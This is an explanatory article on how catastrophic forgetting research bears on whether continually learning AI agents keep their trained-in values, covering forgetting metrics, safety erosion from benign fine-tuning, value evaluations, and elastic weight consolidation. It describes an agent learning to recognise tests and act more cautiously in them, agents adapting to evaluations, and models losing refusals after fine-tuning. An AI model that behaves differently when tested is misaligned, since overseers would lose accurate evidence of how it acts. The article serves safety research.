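# What catastrophic forgetting research predicts about value stability in continually learning agents

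## How forgetting is measured, and how values can be put to the same test

Developers train AI agents to hold certain values and may let them keep learning from their work after release. Whether such an agent will still hold those values a year later is an open question. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this question since 1989, asking how training a neural network on a second task affects its performance on the first. The second round of training often makes the network much worse at the first task, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to train one system on a sequence of tasks or a stream of data while keeping what it learned before.

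A trained-in value is a priority that developers trained into a model, whether or not the model cares about it. Outsiders can observe it only as a consistent pattern in what the model does, refuses and chooses across situations. Value stability is how far that pattern stays the same while the model keeps learning.

### The first demonstrations

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors on the current examples. Engineers normally mix examples from every task the network has to learn, so that training reduces errors on all of them. In sequential training, the network sees only task 1 until it has mastered that task, and then only task 2.

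McCloskey and Cohen tried this with simple arithmetic in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they taught a network 17 sums containing a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. Within one to five learning trials, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. People do much better. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and forgot the first set only gradually.

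The result surprised people who had expected only a little interference. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but they do not. The forgetting is caused by the order of training rather than by a lack of capacity, since the same network learns both tasks when the trainer interleaves them.

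Stopping training prevents a network from forgetting, but also from learning anything new. Any system that learns in sequence has to balance stability, the retention of what it knows, against plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, and methods that improve one often reduce the other. This stability–plasticity dilemma applies to people and animals as well as to networks. An agent that perfectly retains its trained-in values has therefore not succeeded if it can no longer learn its job.

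### Scoring what a network has lost

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task in the sequence, the experimenter tests the model on every task and writes the scores in a row. The table that results has one row per training stage and one column per task. These scores, in percent, are invented, and the table leaves out tests on tasks the model has not yet trained on:

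| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – | – |
| Task 2 | 90 | 85 | – | – |
| Task 3 | 75 | 80 | 95 | – |
| Task 4 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 80 + 90 + 90) / 4 = 80. Papers most often lead with this figure, but it can mislead on its own. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two models with the same average. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second because it has forgotten everything it learned on the first, while the other has the reverse scores because it learned nothing from the second.

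Forgetting is calculated from a column of scores, which tracks one task across the training stages. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines it for each earlier task as the model's best score before the last stage minus its current score. For task 1, that is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Tasks 2 and 3 have each lost 5, so average forgetting is (30 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 13 points. The average excludes the last task because no training followed it. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) still reports this measure.

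Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which subtracts the score just after the model learned the task from the final score. For task 1 this gives 60 − 80 = −20. The two measures differ because training on task 2 improved performance on task 1 before later training harmed it, and only the best-score measure counts the full drop from that peak. For an agent in use, there is a good case for reporting both, because the score just after training is close to what evaluators saw before release, while the drop from the peak shows how much the agent has since lost.

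Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the opposite failure, difficulty learning new tasks, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on all the tasks at once and measure how far the sequentially trained model falls short of it on the newest task. If the reference model scored 96 on task 4, where the model in the table scored 90, the intransigence would be 6 points. Heavy protection of old knowledge lowers forgetting but tends to raise intransigence.

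All of these scores measure what the model can do when tested, and a score of zero does not prove that the knowledge is gone. French describes a second kind of measure, called savings, which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century memory research. Researchers retrain the network on the old material and see how long it takes to relearn it. Networks that failed every test often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases in which they did not.

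### Training stages and learning after release

Developers train a language model in sequential stages before anyone uses it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. After that, a shorter stage taught the models to handle long documents.

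Post-training turned the result into an assistant. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers. The second was preference tuning, which used pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers and training strengthened those that earned a reward. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and defines it as an intermediate phase that uses more specialized data than pretraining and is usually longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pretraining.

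Developers typically introduce the assistant's identity and values only in post-training, after the model has seen the vast majority of its data (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*).

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a model until recently: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies update their models, but as separate versions that they can test one at a time. A model that learns during deployment is no longer frozen, and it can learn in two ways.

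One way for an agent to keep learning is to keep changing its weights. Lawfare reported by early 2026 that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. At that point, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. Weight updates don't have to change the whole network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional weights, whose effect is added to that of the originals.

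The other way is to leave the weights unchanged and store memories, such as notes on past jobs, for later runs of the agent to read. Most current work focuses on this approach. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning in language models as managing context, the text available to a model when it answers.

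The choice affects how easily anyone can undo a bad lesson. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document. But if training has written a harmful pattern into the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably, according to the Oxford Martin paper, and no barrier separates the weights that carry safety training from those that carry skills.

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws two further distinctions. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the agent can drift from the version that evaluators tested before release, and unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far. They are legible if a person can read what the agent has learned, as with a text file of notes, and inscrutable if not. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and they are partly independent. A small weight update can be bounded but inscrutable, and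 a plain-text memory that grows for a year may be readable line by line but still change the agent's behavior a great deal. The essay treats updates that are both unbounded and inscrutable as by far the most dangerous kind.

The Oxford Martin post suggests that regulators might require limits on drift, with automatic re-evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state. Such a rule would have to specify how drift is measured. Limiting how far the weights move limits changes in values only if values depend on that distance, and limiting changes in values directly requires a way to score them.

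### Values as task 1

Applying forgetting research to values means treating the values as task 1 and everything the agent learns after release as tasks 2 to *n*. If this analogy holds, learning harmless, unrelated things should be enough to erode values, and methods that preserve old skills should preserve values too.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, state a two-task version formally. Task 1 is safety training on harmful prompts paired with proper responses, often refusals. Task 2 is fine-tuning on whatever data a customer uploads. The aim is to learn task 2 while keeping the error on the safety data about where it was after task 1. Ordinary fine-tuning does not include that error in its objective, so it does nothing to keep it low. After they fine-tuned two small open models on harmless tasks (school mathematics problems, classifying the sentiment of short texts,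 and code), the models complied with more harmful requests than before.

In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) makes the same connection for agents that never stop learning, and treats keeping them aligned as an instance of the stability–plasticity dilemma. Chan asks whether elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, or replay, which mixes old examples into new training, could hold a core of fundamental values fixed while the rest of the model adapts. Chan also gives a reason to doubt how large the problem is. Catastrophic forgetting affects modern systems less than it did the networks of 1989, because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and because engineers can now use LoRA and replay.

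Suppose column 1 of the invented table shows the percentage of harmful requests that an agent refuses, and the other columns show its accuracy on jobs it has learned since release. The average final accuracy of 80 looks healthy, but it hides a rise in the share of harmful requests the agent complies with, from one in ten at its best to four in ten. So an average across tasks is the wrong summary when one of the tasks is a value.

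Values fit this test only loosely, for several reasons. Pretraining came before the values, so a model that loses its safety training can revert to what it learned earlier, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network started with no training. The later tasks also lack clear boundaries. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish experiments with marked boundaries between tasks from task-free ones, where the mixture of tasks shifts gradually, and an agent's work is much closer to the second kind.

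A more serious difference is that values apply inside the later tasks. A network practising sums with a two rarely needs the sums with a one that it learned earlier, but a coding agent has to decide every day whether to report a failed test honestly. Its work can give it practice in honesty or reward dishonesty. The Oxford Martin post imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from user satisfaction. Users object to its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. CodeBot has learned from the feedback without forgetting anything, but a test of refusals would show the same result as forgetting. Alssum and colleagues make a similar distinction for customer data that contains harmful examples, where the model is trained to contradict what it learned earlier, in addition to any forgetting.

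Forgetting scores also count any gain on an old task as an improvement. But an agent that becomes steadily more suspicious of harmless requests has changed its values too, and its rising refusal rate would be scored as an improvement.

### Four ways to test a value

Forgetting experiments use a test set of correct answers to check how well a model still performs task 1. Values have no such test set, so researchers use substitutes, each of which measures a different part of the pattern of forgetting.

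Refusal of harmful requests is the most common substitute. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Minder and colleagues averaged it over eight benchmarks. Some state the request plainly, some wrap it in persuasion or role-play, and some have an attacker keep refining the prompt. For most benchmarks, they took five answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Such details matter when comparing studies, because a model that complies 10% of the time, independently at each attempt, scores 10% with one answer per request and about 41% with five.

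A low ASR can also be misleading, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Even together, the two metrics cover only a narrow range of behavior. They don't measure whether an agent deceives its employer or takes more access than it needs while doing a legitimate job.

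Questions based on a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave, cover a wider range of behavior. Anthropic, for example, wants its Claude models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them, and not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. The company concedes that its training methods are imperfect and predicts that values will be brittle if they are merely imposed.

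Minder and colleagues wrote ConstitutionEval, a multiple-choice test for their own constitution. Each question has four answers, only one of which complies. A model that had lost a value entirely would still score about 25% by guessing, so a fall from 85% to 55% removes half of the model's margin above chance. A raw forgetting score of 30 points understates that loss.

Other researchers let the model write freely and have a second model judge the result. *Reflect* (2026) scores answers against each principle of a constitution and warns explicitly that this does not measure what people in general prefer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), the judge compares two answers and may declare a tie. It is told to ignore length and fluency unless the constitution mentions them. That format would suit a before-and-after comparison of one agent. But it cannot show whether a model that writes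 or picks the compliant answer would act on it, because a model might retain the skill of knowing the rules long after its conduct had changed.

The AIRiskDilemmas benchmark uses moral dilemmas that force a model to choose between values. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, which favours truthfulness, or hide it so that patients can keep the drug, which favours care. Minder and colleagues used many such choices to compute a rating for each of 16 values with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by whom they beat. They also counted how often the model took an option marked as risky, such as deception.

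This comes closer to measuring priorities than a refusal rate does, because it shows which values the model gives up for others. But the ratings are relative, so if truthfulness drops in the ranking, it may have weakened or another value may have grown stronger. Because models sometimes decline to choose, Minder and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each option, which is only indirect evidence of how it would act. An agent at work also has to recognize the dilemma itself, since nobody lays out the two options for it.

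Simulated agent scenarios come closest to measuring how an agent behaves. The tester gives the agent tools, a job and an opportunity to misbehave, and records what it does. Programs such as Petri can run a model through thousands of these scenarios automatically. The scenarios' main weakness is a lack of realism, which learning during deployment makes worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent with months of memories is hard to imitate in a test, because a synthetic memory bank may be as large as the real one but lack the chains of cause and effect that build up as the agent works. The agent may also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists this among the ways an evaluation could stop being valid without anyone intending it.

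These substitute measures give different results. Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, adding short first-person reflections on the values in their constitution either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining. The midtraining-only model resisted attacks at least as well as the other. But adding the reflections only in midtraining made little difference on the constitution test and brought no improvement in risky choices on the dilemmas. The models' value rankings also differed, with truthfulness and justice at the top for the model that saw the reflections throughout, and learning and creativity at the top for the midtraining-only model. Someone who measured only attack success would have judged the two models about equally well aligned. The study compared two ways of training, so it does not show that the measures would also diverge as one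 agent drifts, but it gives little reason to expect refusal rates to track the other measures.

Filling in a forgetting table means repeating the same tests after every stage. Chan warns that an agent that keeps learning while evaluators keep testing it may adapt to the tests, especially if the results feed back into its training. Testers can avoid this by copying the agent, switching off learning in the copy and deleting the copy afterwards, but repeated testing is still expensive. An agent that updated its weights three times a day would add more than a thousand rows to its table in a year, and Chan judges current evaluations too costly to run continually. Refusal tests are among the easiest to automate, so they are the most likely to be kept when the budget is tight, but they did not detect the difference between Minder and colleagues' two models.

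## Why learning a new task damages an old one

A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so changing the weights for one task usually changes how it performs others. The harm depends on which way the weights move and how sensitive performance on the old task is to movement in that direction.

### The arithmetic of interference

Training scores a network's errors on a task with a number called the loss, which falls as the answers improve. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a small distance against its gradient, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If g₁ is the gradient of the old task and g₂ the gradient of the new one, a small step on the new task changes the old loss by about

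−η (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, the old loss falls, so practising the new task also improves the old one. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and, to this approximation, the old task is unaffected.

The formula does not explain forgetting on its own. A network that has fully learned the old task sits at a minimum of the old loss, where g₁ is zero, so the predicted change is zero too. The damage comes from curvature, which describes how steeply the old loss climbs as a weight moves away from the minimum. If the weights have moved by distances d₁, d₂ and so on, and the old loss has curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on, the old loss has risen by about

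½ (h₁d₁² + h₂d₂² + …)

In a real network the weights also interact, which adds terms for pairs of weights.

Take a network with only two weights, a and b, and an old loss of ½[10(a−1)² + 0.1(b−1)²]. The old task is perfect at a = 1, b = 1, and its curvature is 10 for a but only 0.1 for b. The new task is best at a = 0, b = 3. Suppose its loss is ½[a² + (b−3)²] and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain training on the new task then goes like this:

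| Steps on the new task | a | b | Old loss from a | Old loss from b | Total old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 0.181 | 0.007 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.30 | 2.12 | 0.08 | 2.21 |
| End of training | 0 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The first step does very little harm to the old task, but it moves the network off the old minimum. The old gradient is then no longer zero, and it conflicts with the new task's gradient from that point on. The second step does more than twice the damage of the first. By the end, b has moved twice as far as a, but the change in a accounts for 5.0 of the old task's loss of 5.2. If the new task had needed only b to change, the old loss would have reached 0.2.

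A limit on how far an agent's weights may drift would therefore be a poor safeguard if all weights counted equally, because the harmless change in b would count as the larger problem. Elastic weight consolidation is designed to avoid this.

### Similar tasks interfere, but identical ones do not

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied which new tasks disturb an old one in networks that classify small photographs. They found that the layers nearest the output changed most while the network learned the second task. This led them to a simplified model in which the earlier layers, which turn an image into features, stay frozen and only the last layer learns. In this model, the network's answer to an old image can change only if the new images activate some of the same features.

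Shared features are necessary for forgetting but not sufficient. If the second task is identical to the first, the features overlap completely, but the network is just practising what it already knows. Forgetting should be worst at intermediate similarity, where the tasks share features but need different answers. To check, the researchers blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. The intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

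People cannot always judge this kind of similarity from the tasks alone. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less after training on two more objects than after training on two animals. But when a network had first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on objects hurt its performance on the original objects more than later training on animals did. Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each network had learned to represent. The first had never needed to distinguish animals from objects, so it represented them similarly, and the animals were intermediate in similarity to its original task. The second had learned to separate animals from objects, so for its object classes the new objects were the intermediate case.

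Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested how similarity between safety data and later training data affects safety. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 safety examples each. One version got examples whose internal representations were most like the data it would see next, and the other got the least similar examples. Both started with about 7% harmful answers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose to 44.7% for the version with similar safety data and 39.7% for the other. The gap widened to 10.3 points when they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca training. Greater similarity led to more harmful answers, as expected, but the five-point difference after training on Alpaca alone is small beside the 33-point rise in the version with the least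 similar data.

### Large models have more room, until they fill it

A bigger network should be able to represent different tasks with less overlap. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained image models forgot much less. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Size gave no clear benefit to networks without pretraining. The representations of different classes also overlapped less in the larger pretrained models. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that in simple image networks, the units most active on early data and those most active on later data generally overlapped less as the networks grew.

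Results for language models have been much less consistent. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which forgetting increased as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found the opposite, with small models losing up to 80% of their pretraining progress and large ones keeping more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size lost old skills when they learned a new one through supervised fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most capabilities.

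Part of the disagreement may come from treating model size as the cause when spare capacity matters more. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier outputs. A model pretrained on 20 tokens of text per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, though replay made more difference than size.

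Forgetting also depends on the amount of new training. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in the Pythia family of language models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of loss) at 160 million parameters to 0.1 at 12 billion, but the biggest models had received little new data for their size. When the experimenters extended the training, the forgetting appeared. Larger size may therefore delay forgetting in a continually learning agent without preventing it. Marek and colleagues note that developers who want cheap, fast models train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. This uses up much of the models' spare capacity before deployment.

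### Compassion after helpfulness training and after coding

If values are forgotten in the same way as other learned behaviour, training should damage them most when it uses the representations they depend on and changes those representations to produce different answers. Training on unrelated tasks should do little damage. For example, an agent that learns from a year of giving people advice would be at more risk than one that learns from a year of writing code.

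Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) made a similar comparison in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose midtraining included 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then used LoRA to train one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general questions, summaries and writing tasks, and another copy on 5,000 coding examples with the same settings. The test, ANIMA, poses practical questions in which animals' interests are at stake, and a second language model judges how well each answer considers those interests.

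On the 30 English questions, the model scored 60.2% before further training, 35.7% after helpfulness training and 65.2% after coding training. The drop was far too large to be due to chance, but the gain after coding training was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The coding model scored higher than the helpfulness model on 23 questions and lower on four. One question came from a farmer with several hundred wild horses on the property. The helpfulness model gave costs and permits for culling them. The coding model also suggested culling, but it raised the ethical problem and offered fertility control and rehoming as alternatives.

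The difference also appeared in other languages, although all the further training was in English. On 84 non-English questions, the scores were 38.6% before further training, 22.9% after helpfulness training and 48.6% after coding training.

The reinforcement learning results give less support to the idea that training on unrelated work is safe. With 1,500 prompts instead of 5,000 examples, the helpfulness model's compassion score fell to 15.4% and the coding model's to 30.3%. Helpfulness training again lowered the score more, but this time coding training halved it. The two runs used different reward models to grade the answers, so the gap between them may be partly due to the graders as well as the subject matter.

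A broader test of moral reasoning, MORU, gave mixed results. In an English-only run, the coding model led the helpfulness model by 71.9% to 46.4%. In a run that added Malay and Hindi, they were nearly level, at 51.2% and 52.3%. Seawell and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Hindi, in which the coding model replied more often and both models wrote poorly. But the coding model also led by only 2.8 points on the English scenarios in the second run, which the Hindi answers cannot explain. The result on general moral reasoning therefore looks much less reliable than the one on animals.

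Even the animal result has limits beyond its use of one model, one judge and 30 English questions. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, it is unclear whether coding data does unusually little damage or helpfulness data does unusually much. The researchers did not measure how much the representations overlapped, so the proposed mechanism is an inference. The helpfulness model may also have become worse in general, which could explain a failure to mention the horses' welfare. Its score on ANIMA's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, and two of 20 sampled answers contained garbled text.

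### Why harmless data can still break refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of the gradient conflict idea in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training until its attack success rate was zero, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. With randomly chosen examples, the rate rose to 83.0%. When they instead picked the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data, it rose to 54.2%. Less conflict meant less damage in this comparison, but the model still lost more than half of its refusals. A second way of ranking the examples gave weaker results, and for one version of the model the supposedly safer selection was worse than a random one.

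Other abilities held up better. In a version of Qwen2.5 with the same extra safety training, the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 72.4%, but the model lost only three points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama lost 14. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between refusals and other abilities to curvature. They estimated how sensitive refusals and science answers were to changing the weights in many directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Refusal depends heavily on a few directions, much as the old task in the two-weight example depends on a.

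Alpaca consists of general instructions, so it is closer to Seawell and colleagues' helpfulness data than to their code. The Alpaca result therefore doesn't rule out that distant tasks are safe. However, Alssum and colleagues found that harmless training on mathematics or code also weakened refusals, though these tasks have very little to do with refusing to help a criminal.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a small update in a random direction damages the old task in proportion to the average curvature across all the weights. That damage is close to zero, because there are billions of weights and only a few sensitive directions. Real updates can do more damage because they are not random and they change direction during training. The new task's loss has its own curvature, which can bend a path that starts out orthogonal to the sensitive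 directions until it reaches them.

Damage would grow differently over time on the two routes. If the new gradient points into a sensitive direction from the start, damage grows roughly with the square of training time, as in the first rows of the table. If the training path only bends that way later, Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies this lower bound by 16. A short trial run could then look safe. The proof assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure whether it does, because the calculation requires too much computation for models of this size.

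They tested a simpler score on two small models and seven datasets. The score measures how far training moves the weights, and counts movement more where the curvature of safe behaviour is higher. When they trained all the weights, it separated most of the harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice, from the harmless ones. It did not work well for LoRA, which is a serious limitation for screening an agent's updates this way.

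### Choosing which examples to learn from

An operator who cannot choose an agent's work may still be able to choose which parts of it the agent learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that filters training examples by the size of their gradients, regardless of direction. For each batch, the method first discards examples with unusually high or low loss. It then computes a gradient for each remaining example and keeps those closest to the median size, up to a fifth of the batch. It needs no safety data but adds about 51% to the computation.

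They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on four tasks in a row: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four stages:

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random column shows that training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Capping the size of the gradients barely helped, with a rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5, so the harm seems to come from what the model learns from particular examples as well as from the size of the training steps.

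Bach and colleagues found nothing especially harmful in the content of those examples. In Dolly, the ones with large gradients were often classification tasks and short factual questions. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 202 for the examples with small gradients. The aligned model tended to write long answers, so a short target answer produced a large correction.

This suggests another reading of the compassion experiment, which also used Dolly. Seawell and colleagues left out the classification examples but kept short factual questions. Part of the loss may have come from learning to answer briefly, which leaves little room to mention an animal's interests, rather than from competition between helpfulness and compassion. Training on long, careful helpfulness answers would help separate these explanations.

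The filter also reduced ordinary forgetting. Training Qwen3 on medical questions lowered its mathematics score by 32.5 points without the filter and by 2.5 points with it. Across models, however, more forgetting did not mean a greater loss of safety. With ordinary training, Qwen3 forgot the most, losing an average of 18.5 points on earlier tasks, but had the lowest attack success rate of the three models, while Llama forgot essentially nothing and had the highest. An operator who tested only performance on earlier tasks would therefore have judged Llama the most stable.

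## Protecting the weights that matter: elastic weight consolidation and related methods

In the two-weight example, a trainer who knew that the old task depended mainly on weight a could hold it in place and leave weight b free for the new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights an old task depends on and adds a penalty for moving them. It is the best-known of the regularization methods, which penalize moving a network's weights or outputs away from their earlier state. If EWC worked for values, a developer could measure each weight's importance once, before release, and then let the agent learn without using the safety data again.

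### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from probability theory. Write θ for the full list of weights, A for the old task's data and B for the new task's data. If training is a search for the most probable weights given the data, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

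The term log p(B | θ) is the negative of the new task's loss, which the trainer can compute. The term log p(θ | A) is the log of the posterior from the old task. This posterior contains all the information in A's data about which weights are plausible, and it serves as the prior for the new task. The old data enter the formula only through this posterior, so a trainer who could store it could delete the data.

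The exact distribution is far too complicated to store. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value the weight had at the end of task A. The precision of each curve (one divided by its variance) expresses how firmly the old data pinned that weight down. EWC estimates it with the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over old inputs x and over answers y drawn from the network itself. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the probability of the network's answers. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ equals the curvature h from the previous section, but computing it takes only gradients. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

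The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, so reversing the signs gives a loss to minimize:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and Fᵢ is its importance. The penalty strength λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. The procedure is short:

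1. Train the network on task A and save the final weights.
2. Run a sample of task A's inputs through the network and compute the gradient of the log-probability of its answers for every weight.
3. Square these gradients and average them to get each Fᵢ. Task A's data can now go.
4. Train on task B with the penalty added to the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for task B, and add its penalty before starting task C.

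In the two-weight example, the importances are the old loss's curvatures, 10 for a and 0.1 for b. With λ = 1, training on the new task minimizes ½[a² + (b−3)²] + ½[10(a−1)² + 0.1(b−1)²]. The table compares the result with plain training and with a uniform penalty that spreads the same total stiffness evenly, at 5.05 per weight:

| Training on the new task | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
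| Before it starts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| No penalty | 0 | 3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.835 | 1.331 | 0.14 | 1.74 |
| EWC | 0.909 | 2.818 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

The uniform penalty protects the old task slightly better than EWC does, but it prevents the network from learning most of the new one. With EWC, the network retains nearly all of the old task and learns nearly all of the new one.

This example makes EWC look more accurate than it usually is, because the old loss has no terms for pairs of weights and the penalty reproduces it exactly. Suppose instead that the old loss were ½(a + b − 2)². Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave the loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 would increase it by 2. A diagonal penalty adds 1 in either case, so it discourages a harmless change and underestimates the harm of the other. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion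 Models* (2025) describes a way to keep some of the pair terms with little computation for diffusion models, which generate images, but the diagonal remains the usual choice.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task used the same digits but shuffled their pixels in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Ordinary training on a second shuffle quickly damaged performance on the first. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but stopped the network from learning the second properly. Earlier methods had coped with two shuffles, but with EWC the network learned a long series of them and its error rate grew only modestly.

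Other groups have reproduced the result. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, trained networks on ten shuffles in a row and measured average accuracy at the end. Plain training scored 78.5%, EWC 94.3%, and training on all the data together 97.6%. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

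The Atari experiments were harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues picked sets of ten games from 19 that a network of this type can play at human level when trained on a single game. The agent played the ten games in random order, spending a long stretch on each and returning to each repeatedly. Each game counted 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. Under plain training the total never reached 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned to play several, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks trained on one game each.

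The game-playing agent trained with EWC also relied on a module that recognized which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate store of recent experience for each game. EWC's penalty began protecting a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames. A deployed agent does not get such long, cleanly separated periods on each task, and its developers could not easily reserve weights for honesty.

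### Weights that the old data never exercised

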